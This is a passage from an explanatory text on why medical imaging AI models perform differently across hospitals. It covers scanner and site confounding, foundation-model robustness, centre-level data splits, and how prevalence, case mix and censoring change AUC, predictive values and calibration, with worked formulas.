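They then tried to make the scans comparable by removing the skull, correcting uneven brightness, aligning every brain to a standard one and putting the intensities on a common scale. A random forest still identified which study a scan came from with 97% accuracy after rigid alignment, which only moves and turns the brain, and 99% after affine alignment, which also stretches it to a standard size. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was still between 80% and 97% with maps of grey matter, which should reflect anatomy and not brightness.

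A membership model based on age and sex would have had an AUC of about 0.5 for the same people. Matching the volunteers on age and sex cannot rule out every other difference between them, but Glocker and colleagues attribute the result to the scanners.

To test whether this could mislead researchers, they trained random forests on different mixtures of the two sources to tell women's brains from men's.

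| Scans used | Accuracy, rigid alignment | Accuracy, affine alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, matched | 83% | 80% |
| Cam-CAN only | 81% | 78% |
| UK Biobank only | 84% | 81% |
| Sex ratio of 80:20 in one study and 20:80 in the other | 86% | 85% |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 95% | 99% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81% | 74% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78% | 62% |

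When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, the classifier could get the right answer by recognising the scanner. Its apparent accuracy rose from 83% to 95%, although it was no better at recognising sex.

The last two rows show that performance does not always fall much when the scanner can be identified from the images. With rigid alignment, models trained on one study and tested on the other scored about three percentage points lower than models trained and tested on the second study alone. With affine alignment, which removes differences in brain size, a strong clue to sex, the gap was 16 points.

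### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

The same confounding arises in hospital data without anyone arranging it. Among the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, about 91% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either system, so a network trained to detect pneumonia could use the same clues.

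They tested this by building artificial training cohorts of 10,000 patients from each of the two systems. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. When it was ten times as common in one system as in the other, the network did better on the internal test but not in Indiana.

Confounding can also occur among patients from a single dataset. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched the test patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, scanner maker and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Doctors order urgent scans for patients they suspect of having a fracture, so matching on urgency may also have left a harder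 set of cases. Even so, the result suggests that the network had relied heavily on how the hospital handled its patients.

### Site signatures in pathology

Pathology slides also have site-specific signatures. A laboratory fixes, cuts, stains and scans the tissue, and each step can affect the image's colour and texture. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering six types of cancer and tissue from many hospitals.

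For each of the six cancer types, a network identified the contributing hospital from the images with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead had an average AUC of only 0.623, even though cancer stage varied significantly between hospitals for every type. The images contained far more information about the hospital than a table comparing clinical characteristics could. *Biased data, biased AI* found that even features from a network trained on non-medical pictures could identify which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a slide, with 70% accuracy.

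Howard and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of biology and staining. Using breast cancer slides from one hospital, they asked a network to pick out 23 target slides from 69. In some runs they made the targets biologically different by choosing tumours without oestrogen receptors, and in others they added an artificial staining flaw. When every target had the flaw, the network's AUC was 1.00, and the most effective colour correction lowered it only to 0.934. Real hospitals showed a similar pattern, with the AUC for identifying the site staying above 0.85 after every correction they tried. They concluded that technical differences were the main reason networks could recognise a hospital.

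### Foundation models

A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on vast numbers of tissue images, mostly without diagnostic labels. It converts each small patch of a slide into features, and researchers then use these features to train a smaller model for a particular diagnosis. Training the foundation model on slides from many hospitals might make its features less dependent on any one hospital.

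In January 2025, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* reported that all ten models it tested strongly encoded the hospital an image came from. Their errors in classifying cancers came from confusing an image with images of other cancers from the same hospital.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended this work to 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. They used about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, the models' features revealed the hospital of origin with 88% to 98% accuracy. One model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

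Their robustness index measures whether tissue type or hospital has more influence on which patches look alike to a model. For each patch, the researchers find the patches with the most similar features and count two groups:

robustness index = S / (S + D)

Here S is the number of similar patches with the same tissue type from a different hospital, and D is the number with a different tissue type from the same hospital. The index ranges from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where biology does. The preprint *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

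In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) identified a weakness in the index. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images, fewer than half the patches had any neighbour that was either matching tissue from another hospital or different tissue from the same hospital, so the index left out the rest. Their alternative scores every patch from −1 to 1 by comparing its average distances to the nearest patches of each kind. For 13 of 20 models, the median patch was closer to matching tissue from another hospital than to different tissue from its own. Even in the model with the fewest failures, the hospital mattered at least as much as biology for about 9% of patches.

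The same study found that nearly all the features contained information about both the hospital and the tissue. A simple classifier identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%, and distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99%. A diagnostic model does not necessarily use the hospital information in its features, but models with better scores lost less accuracy when Grisi and colleagues deliberately linked hospital and diagnosis in the training data.

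Hospitals can differ in their scanners, stains and patients all at once. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that three of the five Dutch hospitals in Camelyon used the same model of scanner, and that their images formed a single cluster in the features of a model called Phikon-v2. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and each formed its own cluster. This suggests that scanners contributed more to the differences between hospitals than local patients or staining did.

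Larger and more varied training data still help. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve foundation models were consistently more robust than older networks, although the largest were no better than medium-sized ones.

### Raising the link between centre and diagnosis in steps

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how much harm this information does as hospital and diagnosis become more closely linked. They quantified the link with Cramér's V, which converts a chi-squared statistic into a number between 0 and 1:

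V = √(χ² / (M × min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1)))

M is the number of training slides, |Y| the number of diagnoses and |H| the number of hospitals. For a given strength of association, χ² grows in proportion to M, so dividing by M cancels this out.

Suppose a dataset has 200 slides, with 100 malignant, 100 benign, and 100 from each of hospitals A and B. If diagnosis were unrelated to hospital, we would expect 50 slides in each of the four cells. If 75 of the malignant slides and 25 of the benign ones come from A, each cell differs from that by 25, so χ² = 4 × 25² / 50 = 50 and Cramér's V = √(50 / 200) = 0.5. If every malignant slide comes from A and every benign one from B, V is 1, as in the brain-scan experiment with women from one study and men from the other. Strong links also occur in practice, since the published counts for the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH give a V of about 0.49.

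Carretero and colleagues used four datasets of skin, breast and lung tissue, each with two hospitals and two diagnoses. In the original data, the link between hospital and diagnosis was weak, with a V below 0.1 in all four datasets. They selected training slides to produce V values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 while keeping the number of slides constant. The test slides always had a V of 0, so recognising the hospital could not help a model predict the diagnosis. They tried six foundation models, each with two methods of combining patches into a diagnosis for the whole slide.

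Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell as V rose. The drop was substantial for most combinations, but CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on images paired with text, still performed well on one of the breast cancer datasets at high V. Carretero and colleagues summarised each combination by the area under its curve of balanced accuracy against V, which amounts to its average balanced accuracy over the whole range of V. Across the four datasets, this average ranged from 65% for the worst combination to 85% for the best.

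### Attempts to remove the signature

Harmonisation is meant to remove differences between centres from the data. Carretero and colleagues tested ComBat, a widely used method that estimates how the average and spread of features differ between centres, then adjusts the features to match. It made the summary score worse in 34 of 48 configurations and better in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. It raised the score in 9 of 12 configurations on the Camelyon16 breast cancer slides, once by almost 8 points, but lowered it in 11 of 12 on the other breast cancer dataset, once by more than 8 points.

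This is probably because ComBat cannot separate the effects of hospital and diagnosis when the two coincide. If all the malignant slides come from one hospital, removing that hospital's average also removes the average difference between malignant and benign tissue. However, the summary score combines accuracy with robustness, so some of the decline could reflect lower accuracy even where hospital and diagnosis were unrelated.

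Changing the foundation model has produced better results. Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, trained ten models further to ignore scanner and stain, which raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's features, which had clustered by hospital, then clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer, even though the extra training had not included any of the five hospitals. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports a higher index for every retrained model, with scores tending towards 0.9. At an index of 0.9, one in ten informative neighbours still matches on hospital instead of tissue.

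### Random splits and splits by centre

Researchers often pool patients from several hospitals and divide them at random into training and test sets. Both sets then have about the same mixture of hospitals, so nearly every row of the comparison table will match, however much the hospitals differ.

If researchers randomly split the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the training and test cohorts will both have a mean age of about 51 and a pneumonia rate of about 10%. Zech and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.931 on test patients from the two systems together, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. The pooled AUC was higher because it included pairs of patients from different systems, which the network could often rank correctly by recognising the hospital. The network's AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, which had contributed no training data.

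Randomly splitting images or slides is riskier still, because the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a finding that this can inflate performance estimates by up to 41%. They also tested seven foundation models on nine prostate slides from one institution. Accuracy at grading tissue was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47% to 60% on a slide the classifier had not seen.

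Howard and colleagues proposed keeping all of a hospital's patients in the same fold, one of the parts into which researchers divide the data for cross-validation. Because this could leave a fold with hardly any patients who have the outcome, they used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to assign whole hospitals to three folds while spreading the outcome as evenly as possible. The method matched ordinary cross-validation perfectly for 32 of 58 characteristics and left a serious imbalance for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

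They then trained networks to predict each characteristic under both kinds of split. Keeping each hospital's patients together lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that networks could predict under the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable under the stricter one. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which suggests that the network had been recognising hospitals with different local populations. Predictions of HER2 status in breast cancer and tumour grade in head and neck cancer did not get worse, as expected for features with a visible basis in the tissue. The method can be too strict, because it also discards a true biological relationship if only one hospital has patients who show it.

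In leave-one-centre-out testing, researchers train the model on all the hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each hospital has served as the test. Every patient is used for both training and testing, but never for both in the same round. This gives a separate comparison table and performance figure for each hospital, so readers can see whether the model does worse where the patients or scanners are most unusual.

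Separate results for each hospital also show how much performance varies, which a single average does not. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that was externally tested in 24 cohorts. The average AUC was 0.77, but the range to expect in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. A small hospital's AUC will be imprecise, and the AUC can't be calculated for a hospital where no patient has the outcome.

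Wynants and colleagues reviewed 50 multi-centre studies of heart and circulatory disease and found only one that used this approach, by leaving out one study at a time. In 39, the analysis did not account for patients coming from different centres.

Researchers who hold out some hospitals for testing still cannot test a model on a kind of hospital that is missing from their data. Of the 27 studies in the review that described their settings, 13 had collected all their patients at specialist or academic hospitals. In those 13 studies, whichever hospital the researchers held out, they would still have tested the model on referred patients.

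## How does a difference in patients change the reported performance?

An unchanged model can have different performance figures at another hospital because the patients differ. Differences in outcome frequency, age, severity, sex, biomarker status and length of follow-up each affect the figures differently, and any one of them may greatly change one figure without affecting another.

### Outcome frequency and predictive value

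A doctor who sees a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not. Suppose a network has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 5% |
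|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged (90% of them) | 270 | 45 |
| Patients without the disease | 700 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged (10% of them) | 70 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 270 / 340 = 0.79 | 45 / 140 = 0.32 |
| Negative predictive value | 630 / 660 = 0.95 | 855 / 860 = 0.99 |

The general formula for the positive predictive value is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

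At 5% prevalence, about two in three positive results are false, although the network detects the disease as well as before. The negative predictive value rises as prevalence falls, so a negative result is more likely to be correct where the disease is rare.

Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is 0.90 at both hospitals only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, accuracy would be 0.85 at the first hospital and 0.81 at the second.

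Prevalence affects predicted probabilities too. The calculation is easier with odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. As Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, the odds of disease after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For a network, the likelihood ratio is how much more often a particular image occurs in patients with the disease than in those without it. A pure prevalence shift leaves this ratio unchanged, so only the starting odds differ:

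new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Here π₁ is the prevalence in the training cohort and π₂ the prevalence in the external one. If prevalence falls from 30% to 5%, the correction multiplies the predicted odds by 0.053 / 0.429 = 0.123. A predicted probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, which become 0.49, or a probability of 33%. A prediction of 50% becomes 11%. Without this correction, the network would greatly overestimate the risk of nearly every patient at the second hospital. Its calibration-in-the-large would be the logarithm of 0.123, or −2.1, while its calibration slope would still be 1.

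The AUC would not change, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves patients in the same order. Van Amsterdam proves the more general result that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every threshold if P(X | Y) stays the same. Sensitivity uses only patients with the outcome and specificity only those without, so changing the size of either group doesn't affect them. The result depends on the patients with the disease being the same kind of patients at both hospitals, and likewise those without it.

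### Why sensitivity and specificity vary in practice

That assumption often fails, because a hospital with more disease usually has different disease too. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, and mentions only in passing that the population can affect them. Usher-Smith and colleagues use the term "spectrum effect" for a test performing differently in different groups of patients, and they think doctors and policymakers overlook it too often.

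A difference in patients can change the reported performance because many diseases are the upper end of a continuum. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. A slightly inaccurate test will seldom misclassify someone whose true level is 4 or 12, but it will often misclassify someone at 6.9 or 7.1. Its sensitivity therefore depends on what share of the patients with diabetes are just above the limit, and its specificity on what share of the others are just below it.

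Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a difference in patients by shifting the average level in a population while keeping the limit and the test's measurement error fixed. As the average fell, the disease became rarer and a larger share of cases were borderline. Sensitivity fell, specificity rose, and the likelihood ratios changed as much as tenfold. A test developed in hospital patients will therefore typically miss a larger share of cases in general practice, but give false alarms to a smaller share of healthy patients.

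Real tests show the effect as well. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. Specificity would therefore differ by roughly 2.5 to 12.5 points between hospitals with prevalences of 5% and 30%. If the network in the table had a specificity of 0.94 instead of 0.90 at the second hospital, its positive predictive value there would be 0.44 instead of 0.32.

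Other patient characteristics can also affect reported performance. In one study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, the likelihood ratio of a positive result was 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure up to 140 mmHg and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If a patient had a 30% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise that chance to 88% in the first group but only to 62% in the second.

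Studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately have the mix of patients that most inflates a test's performance. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, researchers test for bacterial infection in 40 patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 from an orthopaedic clinic, and find that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Among ordinary patients, 10% of whom have an infection, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. Adjusting for prevalence corrects only part of the error. A doctor who combined the first pair of figures with the correct prevalence of 10% would calculate a positive predictive value of 78%, when the true value is 50%. Testing an image network on advanced cancers and healthy volunteers inflates its performance in the same way.

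### Age, severity and the spread of risk

Patients with very different risks are easier to rank, which raises the AUC. For example, suppose two cohorts each have 200 patients, of whom 60 die. In the first, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. In the second, half have a 25% risk and half have a 35% risk. A model that gives every patient the right probability is perfectly calibrated in both cohorts.

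In the first cohort, 10 of the low-risk patients and 50 of the high-risk patients die. The 60 who die and the 140 who survive form 8,400 pairs. The patient who dies has the higher predicted risk in 4,500 of these pairs, and the survivor does in 500. In the other 3,400, the two have the same predicted risk, and each tie counts as half a success. The AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74. In the second cohort, the same calculation gives (2,625 + 2,075) / 8,400 = 0.56. No model with the same information could do better in either cohort, and the difference in AUC comes entirely from the patients.

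Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for this effect. For a single predictor that follows a bell curve of the same width in patients with and without the outcome,

AUC = Φ(σβ / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, σ is the predictor's standard deviation within each of the two groups, and β is the amount by which one extra unit raises the log-odds of the outcome. If the odds of death double with each decade of age, β is 0.069 per year. Age alone then gives an AUC of 0.77 where its standard deviation is 15 years, 0.69 where it is 10 years and 0.60 where it is 5 years. Outcome frequency does not appear in the formula.

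The formula was tested on 9,298 patients in Ontario hospitalised with a heart attack. Age alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759. The formula estimated this AUC as 0.790, and a version that allows age to have a different spread in those who died and those who survived estimated it as 0.760. When 33 characteristics were combined into a single score, the AUC was 0.853 and the simpler formula's estimate was 0.855. The formula was least accurate in simulations with very skewed predictors.

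For a model with many inputs, such as a neural network, σ is the spread of the predicted log-odds, and β is 1 if the model is well calibrated. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses this version of the formula to estimate the spread of risk from a published AUC. An AUC of 0.80 implies a spread of 1.19. In an external cohort with three quarters of that spread, the AUC would be about 0.74 even if the model were as accurate as before for each kind of patient.

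The SMD ignores differences in spread, so it can miss the differences between cohorts that affect the AUC most. If the cohorts have different means but the same spread of risk, the AUC may hardly change.

Differences in severity affect the AUC in the same way. A hospital that admits everyone from the mildly ill to the dying has a wide range of risks, while a trial that recruits only patients with stage III cancer has a narrow one. An external cohort from a specialist hospital may have a wider range than the original cohort, so the external AUC can be higher, as it was in two of the thrombosis cohorts. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that several ovarian cancer models had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.95 at oncology centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere.

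Restricting the age range usually lowers the AUC. In a study of half a million Chinese adults, *Development, validation and comparison of multivariable risk scores*, AUCs for predicting stroke fell when the researchers excluded people under 55, which they attributed to the remaining participants being more alike. *Validation of a risk prediction tool for coronary heart disease* used data from 55,802 American nurses to test a score that omits age. Its AUC was 0.71 in women aged 55 or younger and 0.59 in those over 70. The older women may have been more alike, or the risk factors in the score may matter less in old age, and we can't tell which from the AUCs alone.

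### How a mixed-age cohort can beat every age group

An AUC for patients of all ages can be higher than the AUC in any single age group. Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio…*, trained models to identify people with high blood pressure in a Chilean national survey. The main model had an AUC of 0.890 on 1,412 people held out of training, but only 0.760 for ages 15 to 44, 0.742 for ages 45 to 64, and 0.746 for ages 65 and over.

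The overall figure includes pairs of people from different age bands. Many of these pairs match an older person with high blood pressure against a younger one without it, and age alone is usually enough to rank them correctly.

Suppose 10 of 100 younger patients and 50 of 100 older patients have a disease, and a calibrated model has an AUC of 0.70 within each age group. If the model's predicted log-odds follow bell curves, we can also calculate how often a patient with the disease scores higher than a patient without it when the two come from different age groups.

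| Patient with the disease | Patient without it | Pairs | Share ranked correctly | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Younger | 900 | 70% | 630 |
| Older | Older | 2,500 | 70% | 1,750 |
| Older | Younger | 4,500 | 99.6% | 4,482 |
| Younger | Older | 500 | 6% | 30 |
| All | All | 8,400 | 82% | 6,892 |

The AUC is 0.82 in the mixed cohort. If an external hospital treated only the older patients, the AUC there would be 0.70. The model would still rank older patients as well as it did before, so the fall of 0.12 would not be evidence of overfitting.

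Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues argue that the lower figures within age bands do not mean their model is invalid or merely a substitute for age. A version without age still had an AUC of 0.864, although its other inputs, such as kidney function, also change with age. The relevant figure for a clinic depends on which patients its doctors need to tell apart, so a clinic for people over 65 should expect an AUC nearer 0.75 than 0.89.

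### Sex, biomarker status and changing shares

Most overall performance figures are averages over subgroups, so they change when the subgroups' shares change. Suppose a network detects 90% of biomarker-positive tumours and 70% of biomarker-negative ones. If 80% of the tumours in the training cohort are positive, its sensitivity there is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. If 40% are positive in the external cohort, its sensitivity falls to 0.78. Sensitivity depends on the shares among patients who have the disease, which a comparison table covering all patients may not give.

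With two subgroups, the change in the overall figure is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in performance, here 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. Readers can use this to judge quickly whether an imbalance matters. In the study that predicted HER2 status from breast scans, the share of tumours with high Ki-67 differed by 19 percentage points between the training and external cohorts. If the network's accuracy differed by 10 points between tumours with high and low Ki-67, this imbalance would change overall accuracy by about two points. It would have no effect if accuracy were the same in both groups.

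When the biomarker is the outcome, a difference in its frequency acts through prevalence instead, and affects predictive values and calibration.

Accuracy is an average over all patients, and so is the Brier score. The AUC is an average over pairs, which is why it cannot be calculated from the subgroups' own AUCs. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the exact formula:

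AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (PᵢNⱼ) / (PN)

Pᵢ is the number of patients in subgroup i who have the outcome, and Nⱼ is the number in subgroup j who do not. P and N are the totals. AUCᵢⱼ is the probability that a patient with the outcome from subgroup i scores higher than a patient without it from subgroup j. When i and j are the same subgroup, this is that subgroup's own AUC. When they differ, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) calls it the cross-AUC.

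Sudjianto and Liu illustrate the formula with six cases. In group 1, two cases have the outcome, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and one does not, with a score of 0.4. In group 2, one case has the outcome, with a score of 0.6, and two do not, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The AUC is 1.0 within group 1 and 0.5 within group 2, an average of 0.75. But when the groups are combined, the case with the outcome has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of a case with the outcome and a case without it, so the overall AUC is 0.89. If each case in group 2 appeared twice, this would be true of 16 of 20 pairs, and the overall AUC would fall to 0.80.

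Mixing subgroups can also lower the AUC. Suppose a model scores men 0.4 if they have the disease and 0.2 if they don't, and scores women 0.9 and 0.6. It ranks patients perfectly within each sex, but it scores healthy women above men with the disease. In a cohort with equal numbers in all four groups, the AUC is 0.75. At a hospital that treats only women, it would be 1.0. A table of AUCs by sex would not reveal the problem, which arises only when scores are compared across the sexes.

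### Follow-up and censoring in survival studies

For survival times, researchers usually replace the AUC with the concordance index, the proportion of usable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. A pair is usable only if the data show who had the event first, so the shorter of the two recorded times must end in an event, not censoring.

Suppose four patients die after 1, 3, 4 and 6 years, and a model gave them risk scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. With complete follow-up there are six usable pairs. Only the second and third patients are in the wrong order, so the concordance index is 5/6, or 0.83. If the study ends after two years, it records only the first death. The three usable pairs all include that patient, who had the highest score, so the index is 1.0 even though the patients and predictions are the same.

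Censoring during the study has a similar effect. If the second patient moves away after two years, nobody knows whether that patient died before the third or fourth. This excludes the wrongly ordered pair and one of the correctly ordered pairs, so the index is again 1.0. Two hospitals could therefore have different concordance indices just because one lost contact with more patients.

Short follow-up often makes a model look better, since early deaths are usually easier to predict. The highest-risk patients also tend to die first, which can leave survivors who are more alike and harder to rank. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* tested models that predict nursing-home residents' ability to carry out daily activities. Within every age group, the AUC fell as the models predicted further ahead.

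Researchers can compare cohorts fairly by calculating a time-dependent AUC at the same point in both, such as two years. It compares patients who have had the event by then with those who have not. *Risk Prediction of Edentulism in Chinese Adults*, a study of tooth loss, calculates it at two, four and seven years and uses weights to deal with censoring. If half the patients are still under observation when someone has the event, that person counts twice, to represent a similar patient lost to the study. The method assumes that lost patients resemble those who remain, after allowing for any characteristics in the weights, so it would fail if patients left because they were getting worse.

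The length of follow-up also affects calibration. If the death rate is constant, a group with a 40% risk of death over five years has a risk of only about 10% in the first year. If researchers tested a model that correctly predicts the 40% risk on patients with one year of follow-up, and counted everyone still alive as a survivor, the model would seem to overestimate the risk fourfold. Riley and colleagues therefore require external data to include the time of each event and each censoring, and advise checking calibration at every time point for which the model makes predictions.

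### Does the image cause the label, or the disease cause the image?

A difference in patients can act as a covariate shift if the inputs cause the outcome, or as a prevalence shift if the outcome causes the inputs. Castro and colleagues call prediction causal in the first case and anticausal in the second. To tell the two apart for images, they suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label.

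In their example of skin lesions, a laboratory determines from a biopsy whether a lesion is a melanoma. The cancer causes the lesion's appearance, and editing the photograph would not change the laboratory's result, so the prediction is anticausal. If a dermatologist instead looks at the same photographs and labels them "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", editing a photograph could change its label, so the prediction is causal. Outlining a brain tumour on a scan is also causal, because radiologists draw the outline from what they see.

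In an anticausal task, a hospital with more melanomas has a prevalence shift if its melanomas look like those elsewhere. P(X | Y) stays the same, so the AUC should too, but the predicted probabilities need rescaling. In a causal task, a hospital with different patients has a covariate shift. Correct probabilities remain correct because P(Y | X) stays the same, but the AUC may rise or fall.

| What differs between the hospitals | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC | Calibration |
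|---|---|---|
| The inputs, which cause the outcome | Usually change | Stays correct if it was correct for every kind of patient |
| The frequency of the outcome, which causes the inputs | Stay the same | All predicted odds are wrong by the same factor |
| A common cause of the inputs and the outcome | Can change | Can change |

Castro and colleagues note that the stable calibration in the first row requires training data that cover the kinds of patients at the new hospital. A network trained on nobody over 70 may be wrong about people of 85 even if age affects risk in the same way everywhere. Van Amsterdam adds that if the model was already wrong about some patients, its average error will change with their share of the cohort.

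Van Amsterdam simulated both kinds of prediction in three settings. The AUCs below can be calculated from the published settings of the simulation.

| Setting | Prognosis (causal): share with outcome | AUC | Diagnosis (anticausal): share with disease | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 0.70 | 20% | 0.76 |
| General practice | 33% | 0.65 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Hospital | 33% | 0.61 | 50% | 0.76 |

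The diagnostic AUC is the same everywhere, although the disease is two and a half times as common in the hospital as in screening. The prognostic outcome is equally common in general practice and the hospital, but the prognostic AUC differs between them because the hospital patients' risks vary less.

The theory predicts that the AUC varies more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. To test this, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 external tests of models for cardiovascular disease and measured how much each AUC had changed from its original value. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for the prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, only 16 of the tests concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration, so that half of the theory remained untested.

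Many real tasks fit neither category. A diagnostic model may use symptoms, which the disease causes, together with age, which helps to cause the disease. If one hospital's patients are older, the disease may be more common there and healthy tissue may look different, which changes both P(Y) and P(X | Y). The spectrum effect is further evidence that pure prevalence shifts are rare.

Predicting survival from a scan is also ambiguous. Disease severity affects both the scan and survival, but the scan does not cause death. Castro and colleagues say that researchers often treat a common cause like this as an anticausal relationship, whereas van Amsterdam concludes that neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y) need stay the same. The task should behave much like a causal one if the scan captures severity almost completely, but calibration can fail as well if the scan misses much of what determines survival.

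The way a study selects patients can also change the reported performance. Dermatologists biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions leaves out most harmless moles. Castro and colleagues treat selection by appearance as similar to a covariate shift, and selection by diagnosis, such as admission to hospital, as similar to a prevalence shift. If appearance and diagnosis both affect selection, it can create an association between image and diagnosis that does not exist in the wider population. A network could learn that association and perform well on other patients selected in the same way, but poorly on everyone else.

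## How much of a fall in performance is due to different patients?

When a model does worse at another hospital, the difference in patients may account for all of the fall, some of it or none. It can even hide a larger fall if the second hospital's patients are easier to rank. To measure the effect of the patients, researchers estimate how the model would have performed if only they had changed. The gap between the internal result and this estimate is the part due to case mix. The remaining gap, between the estimate and the external result, can reflect overfitting, different scanners, different labels and a different relation between the inputs and the outcome.

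### Benchmark values

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg proposed benchmark values for this purpose in 2010. A benchmark value is the performance a model would have in the external patients if all its predicted probabilities were correct. Calculating one requires the predictions for those patients but not their outcomes.

Take two patients with predicted risks of 80% and 20%. If the predictions are correct, the probability that only the first has the outcome is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that only the second has it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When exactly one of them has the outcome, the model ranks them correctly 0.64 / 0.68 = 94% of the time. For two patients with risks of 60% and 40%, the same calculation gives 69%. The benchmark AUC combines all such pairs:

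benchmark AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Both sums run over every ordered pair of different patients i and j. Their predicted risks are pᵢ and pⱼ, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i has the higher prediction, 0.5 if the two predictions are equal and 0 otherwise. Researchers also call this figure the model-based c-statistic.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 internally and 0.75 externally, and its benchmark in the external patients is 0.79. Case mix then accounts for 0.06 of the 0.10 fall, leaving 0.04.

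The method relies on the predictions having the right spread. An overconfident network might double everyone's log-odds, both at the training hospital and elsewhere. Patients with true risks of 60% and 40% would then get predictions of 69% and 31%. Their order would be the same, so the AUC would not change, but the formula would give 84% for this pair instead of 69%. The benchmark and the remainder would both be too high. Recalibrating the network on held-out patients from the training hospital avoids this.

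For image models, the benchmark also falls if a different scanner narrows the range of the network's scores. The calculation then wrongly attributes an effect of the equipment to differences between patients. Benchmark values are therefore easier to trust for models that use clinical measurements.

### Reweighting by membership probability

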